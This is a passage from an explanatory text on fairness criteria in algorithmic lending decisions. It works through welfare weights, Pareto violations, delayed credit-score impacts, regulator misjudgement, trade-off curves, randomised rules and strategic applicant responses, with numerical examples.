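Hertweck and colleagues respond to the charge that the weights are arbitrary by noting that people who refuse to choose weights still choose them implicitly, as the derivations of the standard criteria show. This is true, but a simple criterion still has a practical advantage. A regulator can check approval rates against a bank's records without trusting anyone's estimate of what a loan is worth, and the bank cannot improve those rates by changing such an estimate.

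## Who gains and who loses when rates are equalised instead of utilities?

A regulator who requires equal approval rates leaves the bank to decide how to equalise them. The bank may lend more to one group, less to the other, or both, and it will usually choose whatever costs it least. Finding out who gains requires comparing each group's utility before and after the rule.

Economists often begin this kind of comparison with the Pareto principle. A change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off, and the original situation is then called Pareto-dominated. Applying the principle requires no welfare weights because it does not involve weighing one person's loss against another's gain. It therefore cannot settle most disputes, in which some people gain and others lose, but a fairness rule that violates it is hard to defend.

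### Implied welfare weights

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, ask what someone would have to value to consider the decisions of a classifier, a model that gives each case a yes or a no, best for society. They imagine a planner who has a fixed amount to lend and maximises the sum of people's utilities, each multiplied by a welfare weight. They then infer the weights from the decisions, much as researchers did for the Mexican cash programme.

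If the planner can divide the money freely, the best distribution is one where an extra unit has the same weighted value for everyone. Otherwise the planner could do better by moving a unit from one person to another. For each person i, this means:

wᵢ × mᵢ = k, and therefore wᵢ = k / mᵢ

Here w is the welfare weight, m is the utility the person would gain from one more unit, and k is a constant. The less someone gains from the money, the more weight the planner must give that person's utility to justify the loan.

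In the earlier income example, suppose a bank treats the poorer and the richer borrower alike when both have a 90% chance of repaying. The bank then implicitly gives the richer borrower's utility 2.7 times as much weight as the poorer one's (0.063/0.023).

Hu and Chen apply the same formula to yes-or-no decisions, where it works less well. If everyone's weight is k/m, a loan has the same weighted value whoever gets it, so the planner has no preference between applicants. The weights would justify the bank's decisions, but would equally justify giving the same number of loans to people the bank refused.

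Their earlier paper, *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), avoids this problem by including the classifier's score in the weight:

weight = f(score) × k / gain from a loan at the person's income

The function f rises with the score, so the planner ranks applicants as the classifier does. Among applicants with the same score, richer ones still need larger weights if money has diminishing marginal utility. If the bank lowers the threshold for one group to make its classifier "fair", the effect is the same as raising that group's scores, so the weights rise for all its members, including the richest.

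The method assumes that everyone who gets a loan benefits from it. If a loan would leave an applicant worse off, no positive weight can justify it.

### Stricter parity, fewer approvals for everyone

Hu and Chen's main result concerns what happens when a regulator tightens a fairness constraint. They use a linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of each person's features and draws a straight boundary between yes and no. The constraint caps the covariance between group membership and this sum (how strongly the two vary together) at ε, so a smaller ε is stricter. Covariance stands in for the gap in approval rates, which is harder for a computer to minimise.

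They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive decision, so any harm they find comes from lost approvals, not from defaults.

Within certain ranges, tightening ε moves the boundary and makes the classifier perform worse without changing anyone's decision, so the decision maker loses and nobody gains. At other points, it turns someone's yes into a no without giving anyone else a yes. Hu and Chen conclude that a regulator who always prefers the smaller ε violates the Pareto principle.

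A small example shows how both groups can lose. Suppose a bank can distinguish three types of applicant but must treat applicants of the same type alike, whatever their group. Each group has 100 applicants.

| | Better-off applicants | Poorer applicants | Bank's profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Type 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Type 3 | 30 | 70 | −100 |

Without a constraint, the bank approves types 1 and 2, a total of 70 better-off applicants and 30 poorer ones. Suppose a regulator then limits the gap in approval rates to 20 percentage points. Lending to type 3 would close the gap but cost the bank 10,000. Refusing type 2 costs only 800, so the bank refuses type 2. The better-off group now gets 40 loans and the poorer group 20. This halves the gap but leaves the bank and both groups worse off.

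One step in Hu and Chen's proof is weak. They count a case as misclassified once it moves inside the margin, a buffer zone around the boundary, but it can still be on the correct side of the boundary. Its decision therefore need not change at the point the proof identifies. The example with three types does not rely on this step, so the conclusion stands.

In 2019, Hu and Chen also tested the idea on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained the classifier with different values of ε and tracked the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than that. Above about 0.175, the constraint had no effect. Below that, the groups' shares rose and fell irregularly as the constraint tightened, and looser classifiers Pareto-dominated some of the stricter ones. A prediction of high income is not a benefit in itself,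 so the test cannot measure how much anyone would lose in practice.

### When extra loans lower a group's credit scores

A fairness rule can also do harm by making a bank approve too many applicants. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how a bank's lending decisions affect credit scores. In their model, a borrower's score rises by a fixed amount if they repay and falls by a fixed amount if they default. Refused applicants' scores stay the same.

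For each group, they draw an outcome curve, which shows how the group's average score changes as the bank approves more of its members, starting with the safest. Suppose a repayment adds 75 points to an applicant's score and a default removes 150. The expected change for an applicant who repays with probability p is then 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p), which is positive if p is above 2/3. The table follows an invented group as the bank approves its members one fifth at a time.

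| Share approved | Repayment chance of the last fifth approved | Average score change in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | +12.8 |
| 40% | 0.85 | +21.0 |
| 60% | 0.70 | +22.5 |
| 80% | 0.50 | +15.0 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −6.0 |

Approving more of the group raises its average score as long as the next applicant's probability of repaying is above 2/3, and lowers it after that. Suppose the bank loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan. It then approves only applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.8, who in this example are 40% of the group. If a fairness rule raises the approval rate to 60%, the group benefits. At 80%, the average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100%, the average score falls, which they call active harm.

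In this model, a bank that maximises profit never causes active harm if it is more cautious than its borrowers need to be. This is the case when the ratio of its losses from defaults to its gains from repayments is higher than the same ratio for the borrowers.

Statistical parity and equality of opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. They are most likely to lower it when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the bank's business. Changing the majority's approval rate would be expensive, so the bank raises the minority's rate to nearly match it. Equality of opportunity may instead lead the bank to approve fewer reliable applicants from the disadvantaged group if it already approves a larger share of them than of reliable applicants in the other group.

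Errors in the data make fairness rules look better. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it already lends that group too little, so a rule that requires more loans is more likely to help.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers and assuming the same score changes as in the table, +75 and −150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned it, statistical parity led to so many loans to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equality of opportunity changed their scores about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned it, neither criterion caused active harm, because the bank was lending so cautiously that it could still make more good loans.

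As an alternative, they suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. The bank then increases lending to the group until it reaches either the top of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit. This approach doesn't compare the groups, but it depends on an accurate model of how loans affect people.

A credit score is a poor substitute for such a model. It measures how risky lenders consider someone, and it falls after a default even if the loan helped the borrower. In the South African trial, loans to borderline applicants improved their finances, although only 71.5% of the borrowers repaid in full. Under the 2018 assumptions, that repayment rate would have raised their scores by only about 11 points on average.

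The model also covers only one round of lending. Researchers have since turned to repeated decisions, and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites studies of how fairness rules affect people's qualifications in the long term and whether groups keep using a system.

### When the regulator misjudges what a loan is worth

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) found in *Protecting the Protected Group* that a fairness rule can harm the group it protects just because the regulator is wrong about people's utilities, even without defaults or delays.

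In their example, everyone benefits equally from getting a loan, whether or not they repay. The regulator doesn't know this and requires equality of opportunity. Each group consists of three types of applicant. With 100 people of each type, the example looks like this:

| | Repay in the advantaged group | Repay in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 75 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Type 2 | 75 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
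| Type 3 | 25 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so its threshold for lending is a 2/3 chance of repayment. Without a fairness rule, it makes 200 loans to the advantaged group and 100 to the disadvantaged group. Among people who would repay, it approves 150 of 175 (86%) in the advantaged group and all 100 in the disadvantaged group.

The bank could satisfy equality of opportunity by lending to type 3 in the advantaged group, which would cost it 125, or by refusing 14 reliable applicants in the disadvantaged group, which would cost it 14. It takes the cheaper option, so the disadvantaged group gets 86 loans instead of 100, while the advantaged group keeps all 200.

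The rule does harm because the regulator misidentifies who is disadvantaged. The regulator looks only at people who would repay, and among them the advantaged group has the lower approval rate.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this kind of harm cannot occur if the assumed and the true utilities agree on which group is worse off without the rule, so the regulator does not need to know the exact utilities. The bank's profit from each group is highest at the level of utility the group has without the rule, and it falls as the bank moves the group further from that level in either direction. If both groups must have the same utility, the most profitable level is therefore between the two original ones. The bank raises the lower group's utility and lowers the higher group's, and everyone in the lower group who would have received a loan without the rule still gets one.

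They also calculate how far the regulator can misjudge people's utilities and still identify the right group. If each person's true utility is between 1/α and α times the assumed one, the regulator has identified the right group when the groups' average assumed utilities differ by a factor of more than α². In the original lending example, the approval rates are 70% and 40%, a ratio of 1.75. A regulator who requires statistical parity there can be wrong about what an approval is worth to anyone by a factor of up to √1.75 ≈ 1.32.

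The guarantee holds only if the bank can use a different rule for each group. In the example with three types, such a bank would refuse 20 better-off applicants of type 2 and still make all 30 loans to the poorer group. Hu and Chen's classifier must use one boundary for everyone, which is why both groups can lose. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect the disadvantaged group where the law forbids separate rules, as it often does in lending.

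The other limit on this result is that a loan must be worth having for everyone who might get one. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that people don't apply for loans they expect to make them worse off. They add that dropping this assumption does not change their results, but it does change the result here. In the earlier lending example with a default cost of 20, the poorer group is worse off in both approval rate and true utility, but the extra loans that parity adds lower its average utility further.

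### Choosing a rule from a trade-off curve

All these studies fix a criterion in advance and then examine its effects. Gupta and colleagues instead calculate the effects of many possible rules and then let the people involved choose among them.

Besides the bank's expected profit and each group's average utility, they use a third function for a social planner, such as a regulator, who judges the distribution between the groups. The planner tries either to minimise the difference between the groups' averages or to raise the lower average as far as possible (maximin).

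Each rule is a point on a graph of the bank's utility against the planner's. A rule is on the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, if no other rule is better by one measure without being worse by the other. The planner represents the applicants here, so a rule on the curve can still be bad for one of the groups.

The four decision rules from the earlier comparison of patterns of justice can serve as an illustration. The profits below are invented.

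| | Bank's profit | Better-off group | Poorer group | Difference | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 100 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Rule 2 | 96 | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Rule 3 | 85 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Rule 4 | 70 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

If the planner wants equality, all four rules are on the curve, because each reduction in the difference costs some profit. If the planner cares about the worse-off group, rule 4 is no longer on the curve, because rule 3 is better for that group and earns the bank more.

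Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in the German credit dataset, which contains 1,000 loan applications. With separate rules for men and women, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility when the planner favoured the worse-off group, but less than 75% when the planner required exactly equal averages. A regulator who chose equality without seeing the curve might not realise how much more utility the bank loses than under a rule that favours the worse-off group, where it loses almost none.

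They also selected rules in the conventional way, by trading accuracy against equality of opportunity, and calculated the resulting utilities. These covered only a small part of the available range, and other rules were often better for both the bank and the planner.

### When a lottery does better than a threshold

A bank can also decide some cases partly at random. Instead of approving everyone above a threshold, it can give each applicant a chance of approval that rises smoothly with p:

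chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (p − γ)))

γ is the value of p at which the chance of a loan is 50%, and β sets how steep the curve is. With γ = 0.5 and β = 10, an applicant whose p is 0.4 has a 27% chance of a loan, one at 0.6 has a 73% chance and one at 0.9 has a 98% chance. With a very large β, the rule becomes an ordinary threshold.

To see why chance can help, suppose one rule earns the bank 100 and gives the two groups average utilities of 6 and 2. Another earns 60 and gives them 3 and 5. If the bank tosses a coin to choose between the rules, it can expect to earn 80, and the groups can expect average utilities of 4.5 and 3.5. The gap between the groups is then 1, compared with 4 under the first rule and 2 under the second, because the rules favour different groups and their inequalities partly cancel out. The lower average is 3.5, compared with 2 and 3.

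The lottery is useful only if no fixed rule does as well. If some threshold also earned the bank 80 and produced a difference of less than 1, there would be no reason to toss a coin. Lotteries help where the trade-off curve for fixed rules lies on the worse side of a straight line joining two of its points.

Gupta and colleagues argue that this happens under an equality objective when the bank gains far more from a success than it loses from a failure. Under maximin, they add a second condition, that the interests of the bank and at least one group conflict. Their proof allows the bank to mix any two rules, but the smooth curve in their experiments can reproduce only some mixtures, so the experiments are a separate test of the idea.

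Their measure of conflict has a flaw. It multiplies the decision-maker's utility for each result by the applicant's and adds up the products. In their hiring data, this sum is positive, which means the employer and applicants want similar things. Subtracting 10 from all four of an applicant's utilities makes the sum negative without changing any of the applicant's preferences.

The researchers tested fixed and randomised rules on five datasets, two of which they generated. The table shows how much of the range between the worst and the ideal combination each kind of rule covered under the equality objective, on data they had not used to select the rules. The range differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

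| Dataset | Assumed utilities (w11, w10, w01, w00) | One rule for everyone: fixed / randomised | Separate rules: fixed / randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 10, −5, −1, 0 | 0.26 / 0.48 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 8, −4, 0, 0 | 0.25 / 0.47 | 0.88 / 0.91 |
| German credit | 10, −5, −1, 0 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.96 |
| Home Credit (98,859 loans) | 100, −50, −10, 0 | 0.01 / 0.30 | 0.94 / 0.98 |
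| Sepsis (4,559 patients) | 100, −40, 100, −20 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.99 |

Randomising helped most when the bank had to use one rule for everyone, which matters where separate rules are illegal. But in the German data, the benefit of a single randomised rule almost disappeared on new cases. Under maximin, fixed and randomised rules differed by at most 0.02 in every dataset.

A lottery has an advantage for individuals too. Two applicants with almost the same p have almost the same chance of a loan, while a threshold may approve one and refuse the other. But the bank will sometimes refuse the safer of two applicants and approve the riskier one, and it has to explain to the safer applicant why chance decided. Gupta and colleagues suggest randomising only the cases where the outcome is most uncertain.

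### Were the utilities measured?

None of the utilities in these experiments come from measurements of what happened to people. The German credit weights are the illustrative ones from Baumann's lending matrix, and the Home Credit weights are the same numbers multiplied by ten. Gupta and colleagues chose the hiring weights partly so that there would be a trade-off to study. They describe the numbers as illustrative and recommend that the people affected help set them.

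They also argue that the general pattern depends on the structure of the utilities, not their exact size. That may be true of the shape of the curves, but a regulator who uses a curve to choose a rule needs to know how large the utilities are. The 98% and 75% figures come from one set of assumed weights.

The bank's utilities matter as much as the applicants'. The bank is assumed to lose only 1% of the loan when a borrower defaults in the German data, and only 0.1% in Home Credit. If the bank earned 5% from a repaid one-year loan, a 1% loss on default would make it willing to lend at any repayment probability above about 0.17. Applicants break even at 0.31, so the bank would want to make some loans that are bad for the borrower.

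Losses this small also make lotteries more likely to help. In a further test on the synthetic credit data, randomising did not improve results when the bank's loss from a default was at least as large as its gain from a repaid loan. Liu and colleagues assumed losses of four or ten times the gain, which is more realistic for a lender that can lose the whole loan. For such a lender, the case for randomised rules is much weaker than it appears from the table.

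The sepsis data have a different problem. The decision is whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and Y = 1 means that the patient survives. A survivor's utility is 100 with or without the ventilator, while a patient who dies has −40 with it and −20 without it, so ventilation can never benefit a patient. In this matrix, treatment does not affect survival, although doctors ventilate patients to improve their chance of surviving.

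### When applicants respond to the rule

A loan rule can also change how people behave before they apply. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) model people who choose their behaviour after learning how the system makes decisions. The system receives only an imperfect signal of that behaviour.

Suppose a loan is worth 10 in utility to a person, and becoming a reliable borrower, for example by cutting spending to pay every bill on time, lowers their utility by 4. In one group, the bank approves 80% of reliable applicants and 20% of unreliable ones. Becoming reliable raises the chance of a loan by 60 percentage points, which is worth 6, so people gain by doing it. In another group, the bank has worse information and approves 60% of reliable applicants and 40% of unreliable ones. Becoming reliable is then worth only 2, so people don't do it, even though they want a loan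 just as much and would find becoming reliable no harder. The second group then has a lower base rate of reliable borrowers, which may seem to justify the bank's caution.

Equalized odds removes this difference, because both groups then face the same pair of approval rates. Patty and Penn prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, it is equivalent to a form of envy-freeness in which nobody who knows their own circumstances, but not yet the bank's decision, would rather belong to the other group. This test compares individuals, unlike the earlier one, which compared group averages.

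Patty and Penn link predictive parity to what happens after the decision. If others treat an approval as evidence of reliability, an approved person may wish to belong to the group whose approvals are more convincing. A system is "prejudice-free" if nobody has this wish. They show that this is equivalent to predictive parity if being thought reliable is worth the same in both groups. Equalized odds and predictive parity generally conflict, so a bank usually cannot prevent both kinds of regret.

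Both results assume that group membership does not affect what people gain from a decision. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to poorer applicants and 5 to better-off ones, and that in both groups 80% of reliable applicants and 20% of unreliable ones are approved. Being reliable is then worth 6 to poorer applicants and 3 to better-off ones. If the effort it takes is equivalent to a loss of 4, only the poorer applicants will make it. The groups behave differently despite having the same error rates, and equalising their incentives would require different rates.

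Patty and Penn also summarise their separate study of what happens in hiring when an employer cannot see which group an applicant belongs to. Hiding this information can help both applicants and the employer, harm both, or help one and harm the other. The result depends partly on what each side already expects of the other. For instance, if applicants expect an employer to ignore their qualifications, they have little reason to acquire any, and the employer has little reason to look for them.
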